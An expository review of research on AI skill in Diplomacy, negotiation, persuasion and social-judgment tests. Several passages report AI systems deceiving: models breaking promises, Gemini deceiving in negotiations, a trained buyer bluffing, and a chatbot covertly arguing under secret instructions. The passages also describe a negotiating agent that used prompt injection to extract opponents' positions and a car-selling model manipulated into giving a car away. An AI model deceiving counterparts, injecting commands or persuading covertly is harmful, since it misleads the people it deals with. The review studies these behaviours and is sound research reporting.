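Zijlstra can also judge whether the programs found ideas that were new to strong players, which transcripts and counts can't show. He was playing Austria in the game where Diplodocus moved early into an Austrian home centre. The program then repeatedly supported his units in ways that had no tactical use. When he took this as an offer of alliance and left himself a little exposed, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. In another game, Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland, later fought its way back and ended in an extremely strong position.

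When under attack, Zijlstra now heads for Scandinavia or Iberia instead of prioritising his home centres. He says this helped him match Diplodocus for much of one tournament. He still won't copy its full German opening, which stakes the game on one alliance, though he suspects doing so would improve his average.

Zijlstra is describing memorable games, though, and he can't know whether the useless supports were a lure. The program may have rated them no worse than its other options.

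### General-purpose models without a planner

Cicero had a planner made for Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets any language model play the full game, including messages, without special training. The software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and keeps a private diary for the model.

Each model in the comparison played France 20 times against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. It earned points for the years it survived and the centres it held, with a bonus for an early win. A France that survived to the end with only its three starting centres would score about 28. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, the Chinese model Kimi-K2 40.6, and the small Gemma 3 12B 29.4. Larger models generally did better. No people played, so the scores don't show how these models compare with human players.

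Some of the play was weak. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. A small model, Mistral-Small, ordered its units to stay put 58.9 per cent of the time. More aggressive instructions, including a line that called its units conquistadors, cut this to 24.1 per cent. Similar instructions raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three games in ten to nine in ten. A general-purpose model's score therefore depends heavily on its prompt, and a low score may understate what it can do.

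Four of the models broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises on average, according to another language model that compared their messages with their orders. They broke promises of support or joint attack much more often than promises to stay out of the way. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes, since a model can break a promise it planned to keep if it gives invalid orders.

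Li and colleagues had three models write replies in 1,000 real negotiations and found that the models offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. Further training on messages from successful players made the models' style more human, but the researchers didn't test whether this helped them win more games.

Training on moves has a clearer benefit. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play Diplomacy without messages. They used piKL, the planning method behind Cicero and Diplodocus, to estimate the value of orders in computer-generated games. The language model then learned to favour the orders that piKL rated higher, choosing orders for one unit at a time.

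| Version of the language model | Average score against six copies of an older imitation program |
|---|---|
| No special training, all orders at once | 0.2% |
| Special training, all orders at once | 0.8% |
| No special training, one unit at a time | 9.9% |
| Special training, one unit at a time | 29.4% |

In a pool of programs, the trained model scored 23.0 per cent and Cicero 20.8 per cent, with neither looking ahead during the games. The trained model used an estimated 1.5 per cent as much training data as Cicero. It also won more than an equal share of games against six copies of Cicero that did look ahead. A language model can therefore choose strong moves without planning during play, although this one learned those moves from a program that plans ahead.

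Models without such training seem to have trouble working out how different players' orders interact. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted how the Diplomacy board would change if one player gave different orders. Models trained for the task did much better when they could also see the other players' orders, but models that were only prompted showed no comparable gain.

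### People and models in the same conquest game

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) put people and general-purpose models in the same games. The game is a simplified version of the board game Risk with four players and 12 territories, and each player has a secret goal of controlling two regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn they can send troops to help an opponent and start one private conversation, but no deal they make is binding.

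Forty students and staff from the researchers' university played 82 games, each with one person against three models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with a model in the person's place, either one picked at random from six or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six.

| | People | Random choice of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
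| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People won far more often than the mixed group of models and about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 82 games each, a true lead of ten points for either people or Gemini would also fit the data. In a broader analysis of the games, GPT-5.2 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast were also roughly level with people, while three weaker models ranked below them. The people were new to the game, so they weren't experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026, and the models tested were not the latest.

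The largest difference was in bargaining. People almost never promised troops, yet they received more promises of troops than the models did. They closed deals at a rate well below the models', even by the figure of 83.5 per cent that the paper gives in one passage. O'Neill and colleagues also call people significantly less reliable partners, but the difference in agreements kept was significant only against Gemini 3.1 Pro. But another model, which read Gemini's private notes, judged that Gemini had been deceptive in 31.2 per cent of its negotiations. The researchers had no such notes for people.

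In a larger set of games, a few sentences of advice to drive harder bargains raised the models' win rate from 22.2 to 30.9 per cent, and advice to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7 per cent. The models apparently don't bargain as hard as they can by default, perhaps because developers train them to be helpful assistants. All the opponents were models that readily accepted offers, so the same advice might help less against people. A model that couldn't negotiate won only 12.3 per cent of the time, so messages clearly mattered here, unlike in the games between copies of Cicero.

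Results from other games vary with the model and the task. In *RuleSmith* (2026), people beat a small model with 8 billion parameters in 48 of 60 strategy games, though the human players were the researchers themselves. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested models on a repeated game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. The models did as well as the best of 240 classic strategies, but they adapted more slowly than people when an opponent changed strategy.

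In *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 newer models played a total of 54 one-on-one war games against each other. They made many diplomatic offers but accepted peace only once. About 58 per cent of their illegal moves came from losing track of the map or of what they could see. GPT-5.5 was undefeated, but it played only seven matches, none against a person.

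## Negotiation and persuasion experiments with human counterparts

Cicero changed people's planned moves in about one attempt in nine. Talk is only part of what decides the result in Diplomacy, but it decides nearly everything when two sides bargain over a price. In a bargaining experiment, researchers can also set the worst price each side can accept, so they know exactly how well each side did.

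### How to score a negotiation

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $60 for a printer and a buyer will pay no more than $100. The $40 between the two limits is the surplus. At a price of $70, the buyer gains $30, or 75 per cent of the surplus, and the seller gains $10.

A buyer's average share of the surplus in completed deals leaves out the negotiations that fail. A tough buyer who takes 75 per cent of the surplus but closes only half the deals averages 37.5 per cent across all negotiations. A softer buyer who takes 45 per cent and closes nine deals in ten averages 40.5 per cent.

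The two sides can also increase the surplus. If next-day delivery is worth $15 to the buyer and costs the seller $5, they can add it and raise the price to $80. The buyer then gains $35 and the seller $15, so both do better than before and their joint gain rises from $40 to $50. Researchers often measure the counterpart's satisfaction as well, since a seller who feels cheated may not deal with the buyer again.

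Outside the laboratory, a buyer who pays $70 never finds out whether the seller would have taken $60. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, explain why people withhold such information. Both sides share the gains from openness, but only the person who discloses risks exploitation. For example, a buyer who admits to needing a printer tomorrow may have to pay more for it. They cite a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which one agreement in five failed to include something that both sides wanted.

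Reaching a deal can also be misleading feedback. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulated trade talks among six countries, all played by language models, in which an exporter might be unable to deliver what it had agreed to sell. A model with a simple prompt reached agreement 75 per cent of the time but scored only 57.1 on an index of economic health once the deals had taken effect. A system that reviewed how its earlier deals had turned out improved from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 rounds, while a version that couldn't carry lessons between rounds reached 65.2.

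### Models that gave too much away

*Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023) is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5. Visitors at a public event haggled with the model over a used car. The model's asking price was $45,000, and both sides knew that similar cars sold for between $10,000 and $50,000. The average agreed price over 41 negotiations was about $21,700. A quarter of the buyers failed to get below $30,000, while about a tenth paid less than $10,000. The model gave the car away after one buyer told it that it was a kind-hearted pirate and that an atomic bomb would destroy the world unless it did so.

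Persistence also worked. A buyer wrote that without an airbag the car was worth only scrap value, and the model dropped its price to $3,000. The buyer pasted in the same sentence again and the price fell to $2,000. Another buyer offered $20,000, but the model refused to go below $40,000 and lost the sale. Most of the people Schneider and colleagues interviewed afterwards said the conversation felt natural. The model appears to have imitated a car seller fluently, down to offering to meet in the middle, but it judged poorly when to stop conceding. Its instructions told it to negotiate hard but set no minimum price, which probably made the problem worse.

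*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two 2024 models, in a trading game without conversation. Each of the three players starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another values them at 90, both can gain by trading blue for green.

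In games with chips of three colours, people captured 59 per cent of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o captured 62 per cent, but they bargained differently. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered, and other people often refused. The models tended to offer more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other models usually accepted. More of the models' proposals than people's would have left the proposer worse off.

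Yang and Nyarko cite this as evidence that models concede when a human counterpart would not. The experiment supports that only indirectly, because people traded only with people and models only with models, so generous models were dealing with other generous models. Against people, the same generosity would probably have put models at a disadvantage, as it seems to have done in the conquest game where people collected far more promises of troops than they gave.

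A program written specially for the game did better than either, with 74 to 80 per cent of the possible gain. It began with every set of values the other players might have, discarded those that didn't fit the trades they accepted or refused, then proposed the trade with the best expected payoff. Qian and colleagues also had the models draft several proposals and choose among them, which made little difference.

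### A competition between negotiating agents

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to each write instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Each agent bargained with every other over a chair, a tenancy and a job, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Agents were judged on the value they claimed for themselves, the total value created, the counterpart's satisfaction and the number of turns needed.

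The agent that claimed the most value cheated by using prompt injection, which means putting commands in a message that the receiving model then follows. This made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. When an opponent later offered less than it had revealed, the agent responded with "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents' satisfaction was in the bottom 4 per cent, which sharply lowered its overall score.

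Before negotiating, the agent with the best combined score wrote out its goals, its acceptable price range, the point at which it would walk away and what the other side probably wanted. It also had safeguards to keep these notes from its opponents. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed.

Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but claimed less value in each. More dominant agents claimed more when they reached a deal. But the instructions differed in many other ways, and every opponent ran on the same model, so it isn't clear that warmth itself made the difference or that it would work as well on people. Vaccaro and colleagues also ran a contest in which 259 people negotiated with the agents a total of 1,550 times. That was too few negotiations to rank the agents, but people's satisfaction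 ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with the models' ratings, so people and models seem to rate roughly the same treatment highly.

### Training on the surplus

Price bargaining becomes a much kinder domain if somebody reveals both limits after every deal. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, in effect did this for a model with 30 billion parameters. It practised buying real Amazon products from a seller played by another copy of the same model. When a deal was possible, its reward was

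(buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

In the printer example, a price of $70 earned 0.75, ending without a deal earned 0, and a buyer that offered more than its own limit earned −1. For some products the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so the right choice was to walk away.

| Buyer, tested on new products | Average reward | Deals reached | Share of surplus when a deal was reached | Offers above its own limit |
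|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | 73% | 24% | 10.4% |
| After training | 0.77 | 92% | 84% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% | 0% |

For one product with a list price of $70, the buyer's limit was $56. The untrained model opened at $50 and agreed to $56 on its second turn. The trained model opened at $10 and bought the product for $30, after falsely telling the seller that it could go no higher. It still had $26 left, and nothing in the reward discouraged bluffing.

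Early in training, the model lowered its opening offers until sellers began to walk away. It then raised them a little, and later lowered them again without losing deals. Liu and colleagues attribute this last stage to growing skill at persuasion. Alternatively, the model may have learned how long this particular seller would hold out.

A test against an unfamiliar seller, GPT-5.4, partly addresses that doubt. The trained buyer's average reward fell to 0.41, but GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer fell to 0.18, so the trained model kept its advantage against a tougher opponent. It closed fewer deals, though, at 75 per cent compared with 91 per cent. No people took part, and a human seller might well refuse to continue after an offer of $10 for a $70 product.

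### A neutral intermediary

A third party that both sides trust can ask each of them what they want. Yang and Nyarko tested GPT-4.1 in this role with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In one group, the pair's agreement was final. In the other, the model interviewed each person confidentially after the pair had agreed, then proposed a revised deal that took effect only if both accepted it. Because the price was already fixed by then, a buyer could admit to an urgent deadline without the seller using it to charge more.

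Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87 per cent. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the other group. The model did not change the price in 73 of the 75 proposals. It added terms, such as when payment was due and who would handle the transfer, that the pairs' own agreements rarely mentioned.

The value of those terms is hard to judge because Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction, not what the agreements were worth. The other group was not interviewed, and some people may simply have enjoyed the attention. Participants also knew that their bonus depended on the whole agreement, including terms other than price, so they had a reason to accept any harmless addition. Still, an older computer system that relied on preferences people had entered before negotiating improved only 21 of 163 inefficient deals,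 so asking people afterwards, in ordinary conversation, may be an advantage. The experiment had no human mediator for comparison, so it is unclear whether the model is better at this than a person.

### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested several leading models against increasingly skilled people. The four experiments had nearly 7,000 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation with a person or a model that tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes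 of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with a chat about something else | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Persuaders also get poor feedback, since people rarely report how far their opinion has moved. In eight hours of coaching, 43 of the debaters saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. Lack of feedback may therefore explain little of the gap, though eight hours is a short time to change habits formed over years.

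The fourth experiment used real money. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers raised it by about 7p. The stakes were tiny, and the canvassers, who are used to speaking to people, had to type.

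Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the human persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the donation group another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

### Reading the person or supplying more facts

The second experiment partly separated two ways a persuader might succeed, by working out what matters to the other person or by producing more arguments. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A second version of the AI had to write messages of about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before sending them. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 per cent interval −1.7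 to 1.6).

The AI lost more of its lead in short messages than it should have if its main strength had been reading people. The slower version made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

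The slowdown changed message length, speed and number of claims together, so it doesn't prove that the claims were what persuaded people. Longer messages also leave more room for tact. The models had instructions to persuade with information, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well they could persuade by building rapport, though the human conversations offer some evidence about that approach. In most of them, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

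Even at human speed, the AI matched champions who had practised for hours. It kept people talking for longer (6.4 turns against 4.7), so it probably still wrote more in total. It's unclear whether volume explains the donations, because the researchers didn't slow the AI down in the donation experiment.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these studies, researchers arranged for participants to listen to the arguments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another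 group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while the effect of a covert argument might have had weeks to fade. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, less than a third of the open one.

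The chatbot had few opportunities to mention basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention. Users in the group still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it.

This chatbot had better information about its users than the AI that faced the debaters. People had used it for a month, and the researchers had asked those who already used another chatbot to bring over a summary of their preferences. But it had far less room to argue. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Velez and colleagues also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings.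 The top third had an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations over the eight weeks, compared with 0.8 for the bottom third, but there was no sign that their opinions moved further. Both groups had too few of these conversations to show what frequent mentions would do.

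## Social judgment tests, scored by expert agreement or by what people did

Most studies of models' social skill use written tests rather than measuring how much a persuader changes opinions or donations. In a situational judgment test, people read about an awkward moment at work and pick the best and worst of several responses. In emotional intelligence tests, they read about a situation and judge what someone in it probably feels, or how best to handle the feeling. Tests of theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe and want, often use stories in which a character doesn't know something the reader knows.

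### A dispute between colleagues

*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) gave five chatbots a German teamwork test with 12 situations. In one, two colleagues are arguing about how to do a shared task. The options are to ask an uninvolved team member to mediate, to postpone the discussion, to refute the colleague's arguments or to insist on one's own solution. The answer key comes from 109 team development consultants with an average of about 16 years' experience, who rated how effective each option was.

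Test-takers gain a point for each best or worst option that matches the key and lose one for choosing the exact opposite. Scores run from −24 to 24, and guessing averages zero. Over ten attempts each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, Microsoft's Copilot 17.5, you.com's assistant 16.8, ChatGPT 14.5 and Gemini 13.9. A group of 276 people applying to become pilots averaged 14.2, significantly below the top three chatbots. The applicants had good reason to try hard because the test was part of their selection, but their average age was 21 and they weren't experts in teamwork.

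In one situation, no chatbot chose the experts' best option in any of its ten attempts, though 59 per cent of the applicants did. The chatbots' ratings of the options also correlated more strongly with one another (0.81 to 0.98) than with the experts' ratings (0.78 to 0.87). As with the models that took the Colombian law test, a second chatbot may just repeat the first one's mistake.

### Why agreement with a panel is weak evidence

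The answer key records what experts recommend, as does much of the text that models learn from, such as management handbooks and advice columns. A model that imitates this text well should agree with the panel. The researchers chose a test whose key is available only on request, so the chatbots are unlikely to have memorised the answers, but they could still score well by learning the advice behind them.

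Suppose a test describes 100 conflicts and scores answers by whether they match an expert panel's favourite response. That response works best in 85 of the conflicts and is a mistake in the other 15. A model that always chooses the panel's favourite scores 100 per cent, while a model that always chooses what would work best scores 85 per cent. The test ranks the better adviser lower, and readers can't tell this from the scores.

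The best defence of these tests is that people's scores predict their job performance, so the panels must be right fairly often. But people probably learn good advice and how to use it together, by dealing with colleagues, while a model can learn the advice from books alone. Mittelstädt and colleagues say it is unclear whether the link between scores and behaviour holds for chatbots. A chatbot could score high on this test through either transferable judgment or fluent imitation, so the high scores don't help much in telling which it has.

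### Emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models each of five tests ten times in the winter of 2024–25. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people.

| What test-takers do | Where the answer key comes from | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
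| Choose the most effective action for someone in distress | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| Name the likeliest emotion | A theory of which events cause which emotions | 78% | 60% |
| Name two emotions that a character feels together or in turn | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| Say what they would think in an upsetting work situation | A list of helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
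| Say how they would respond to someone else's emotion at work | A theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

The human test-takers were mostly students, university staff and online workers who took the tests when psychologists first validated them. The models therefore beat ordinary test-takers, not professionals. Basing the answer key on a theory doesn't remove the circularity either, because a model may have read the theory in a textbook.

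Memorised questions probably don't explain the results. The models led by 18 to 26 points on the first three tests in the table, whose full question lists are online, but by 30 points on the last two.

The models' lead on the fourth test may come partly from people answering honestly. One question describes a boss who complains about neglected projects just after the test-taker has finished an important one. People lose points if they admit that they would blame themselves or dwell on how unfair the boss is. A model doesn't have to control its temper, so its score shows only that it knows which thoughts psychologists recommend.

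Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, including the answer keys, and gave the old and new versions to 467 people. Average scores were almost the same, 62 per cent on the originals and 63 on ChatGPT's versions, but scores on individual tests differed a lot. On the first test in the table, people agreed with ChatGPT's key 93 per cent of the time and with the original key 69 per cent of the time. On the third, the figures were 47 and 68 per cent. The 47 per cent score could mean that ChatGPT wrote hard questions or that some of its answers were wrong.

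### Stories about what someone believes

In a false belief story, one character puts an object in a box and leaves, and another moves it to a cupboard. The test-taker has to say where the first character will look for it. The answer follows from the story, so the test doesn't need an expert panel.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared three models from 2023 with people on five tests, each using a different kind of story or remark. The study, including follow-up experiments, involved 1,907 people. Four of the tests had already been published, so the researchers wrote new items for them that kept the logic but changed the details. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old ones. It matched people on false beliefs and beat them at understanding irony, hints and stories about things like misdirection, though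 small changes to the false belief stories could make it answer wrongly.

Even so, equal scores may not reflect equal ability. People find false belief stories difficult partly because they have to set aside their own knowledge of where an object is. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a model with no perspective of its own doesn't have to do this.

GPT-4 did worse than people only at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes she will replace them. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 typically answered that the story didn't make this clear, which was scored as wrong. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 always answered that the speaker didn't know, so it could make the inference but hadn't committed to it in its first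 answer. That first answer is arguably correct, since the story never says what Lisa knew, so the scoring partly rewards reading the story the way most people do.

Meta's LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model overall, got a nearly perfect score on the same test, but in every story the right answer was that the speaker didn't know. The researchers then wrote versions in which the speaker seemed to know and others that left it open, and LLaMA2 answered both in much the same way. It also answered in every case that somebody had made an offensive remark. Its high score therefore probably came largely from a bias toward answering that the speaker didn't know. GPT-4's answers changed with the evidence, much as people's did.

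In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend more controls of this kind, which animal researchers use to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations.

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) used newly written questions about chains of belief, such as what one person thinks another believes a third person knows. GPT-4 performed at adult level overall and above it on chains with six levels. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may well do better, but a higher score still wouldn't show how they reach their answers.

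### Predicting how people will respond

Researchers avoid the circularity by using people's behaviour as the correct answer. In a survey experiment, social scientists show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' average answers to a question. The difference is the effect of the message.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict such effects. They gave it a description of an invented American, one of the messages and the survey question, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for each message with a representative range of invented people, then compared the average answers for the different messages. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results.

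The final version appeared in Nature as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026). It covers 70 preregistered experiments (the researchers committed to a plan in advance) with 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. A second dataset came from 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once. The correlations between GPT-4's predictions and the results were lower there, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

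To rule out memorization, the researchers looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted publicly by GPT-4's training data cutoff. The correlation on these studies was 0.90 in the working paper, and the Nature version also reports high correlations.

This result is the strongest evidence of transferable judgment from these social tests. GPT-4 couldn't have read the answers, which came from thousands of members of the public rather than a panel whose advice it might have learned. But many survey experiments resemble older ones, so even a new study may be familiar to the model. A model that imitates people's answers can also predict their average without understanding why a message works.

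Correctly predicting results that pooled experts got wrong would be stronger evidence, because a model can't do that by copying expert opinion. There is a hint of this in the Nature study, where combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave better accuracy than either alone, according to Bickley, an economics researcher at the Queensland University of Technology. GPT-4 was therefore not just reproducing the human forecasts, though averaging any two sets of forecasts with different errors tends to improve accuracy.

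Researchers can also rule out memory by having the model make its predictions before the results exist. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted the pattern of people's answers months before anyone had seen the questions. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) had no such safeguard in its choice of material, because it used 276 experiments on real-world behaviour from well-known economics papers. Its system predicted 78 per cent of the outcomes correctly but did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

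### Effects of the wrong size

GPT-4 was better at ranking messages than at estimating how well they worked. Bickley notes that its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation doesn't measure this error. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is still a perfect 1.

The error matters when researchers plan a study, because the number of participants they need is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If they expect an effect of 8 points and the true effect is 4, they will recruit only about a quarter of the people they need.

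Halving every prediction wouldn't be a safe correction, because models sometimes underestimate effects. In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini predicted how often people would click on different versions of news headlines, and its predictions recovered only 39 per cent of the real effect. The two studies used different models and methods, and this one measured what people did rather than what they said in a survey, so it isn't clear why the errors went in opposite directions.

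Models also do worse when an effect depends on a second factor (an interaction), as when a message persuades young people but not old ones. *The AI interviewer* cites a test in which GPT-4 simulated 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions.

Further training on people's recorded answers can help models predict how people will answer. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on data from a collection of 210 experiments with 2.9 million responses. On studies it was not trained on, its predicted spread of answers was 26 per cent closer to the real one than before the training, and it beat GPT-4o by 13 per cent. This is still imitation training, but the test is to predict what people answered, so imitating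 them well is the same as being accurate.

### Averages and individuals

Predicting an average is easier than predicting one person, because individual errors can cancel out. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) describes an experiment that used two-hour interviews with 1,052 people to build a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80 per cent of their answers, their simulation would get 68 per cent right.

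Other results are less encouraging. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (2026) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, tested this "digital twin" on new tasks in areas such as politics, privacy and creativity, and found five systematic distortions. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, also reports that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they represent.

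### Predicting the results of neuroscience studies

Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested predictions about what brain cells will do, which a model can't make by answering as a survey participant would. They used pairs of abstracts, the short summaries at the start of scientific papers. One abstract in each pair was the original from a recent issue of the Journal of Neuroscience, and the other had the same background and methods but a different result. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) gives the example of changing "decreases" to "increases".

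Models chose the real abstract 81.4 per cent of the time, compared with 63.4 per cent for neuroscientists and 50 per cent expected from guessing. The 171 neuroscientists had about ten years' experience on average and judged nine cases each, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*. A model with extra training in neuroscience reached 86 per cent, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*.

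The experts were tested on their own discipline, so this comparison is more demanding than one with students or pilot applicants. But neuroscience is a broad field, and a specialist in memory may know little about cell development. A model might also identify the altered abstract from slightly odd wording rather than from the plausibility of the result. The models' lead was larger on the 200 altered abstracts written by experts than on the 100 written by GPT-4, so the models weren't succeeding just by recognising another model's style.

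The dates are a weaker safeguard here than in the survey study. The abstracts that GPT-4 altered came from papers published in 2023, but neuroscientists often post drafts online long before journal publication, so the models could have seen the results in training. Predictions made before the experiment would rule that out. They would also be closer to what scientists need, because scientists planning a study don't have two finished abstracts to choose between.

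## Tests that change the question to see whether the skill carries over

A high score doesn't show whether a model worked out the answers or recalled similar ones. Researchers can learn more by changing the questions. If only a patient's name changes, the model should give the same diagnosis. If the changed question says that her appendix was removed years ago, the model should no longer suggest appendicitis. A model that matches familiar wording may drop a correct diagnosis when the phrasing changes, or still suggest appendicitis because the rest of the story fits.

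Researchers seldom give people the altered questions too, so they often can't tell whether a change would have made the questions harder for anyone.

### Medical questions with the answer removed

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models then answered those 68 questions in both forms.

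All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93 to 84 per cent and OpenAI's o3-mini from 96 to 79. Llama 3.3 fell from 81 to 43 per cent, and the other three models lost between 26 and 37 points. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least, so training a model to reason at length probably helps with this kind of change. None of the six is a current model.

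Bedi and colleagues see the drop as a sign that models rely on familiar answer patterns. But the altered questions also demand more knowledge, because a model has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong, rather than just pick the best one. Medical students might do worse on them for the same reason, but no people took the test. The right answer to all 68 altered questions was "None of the other answers", so a program that always chose it would have scored 100 per cent.

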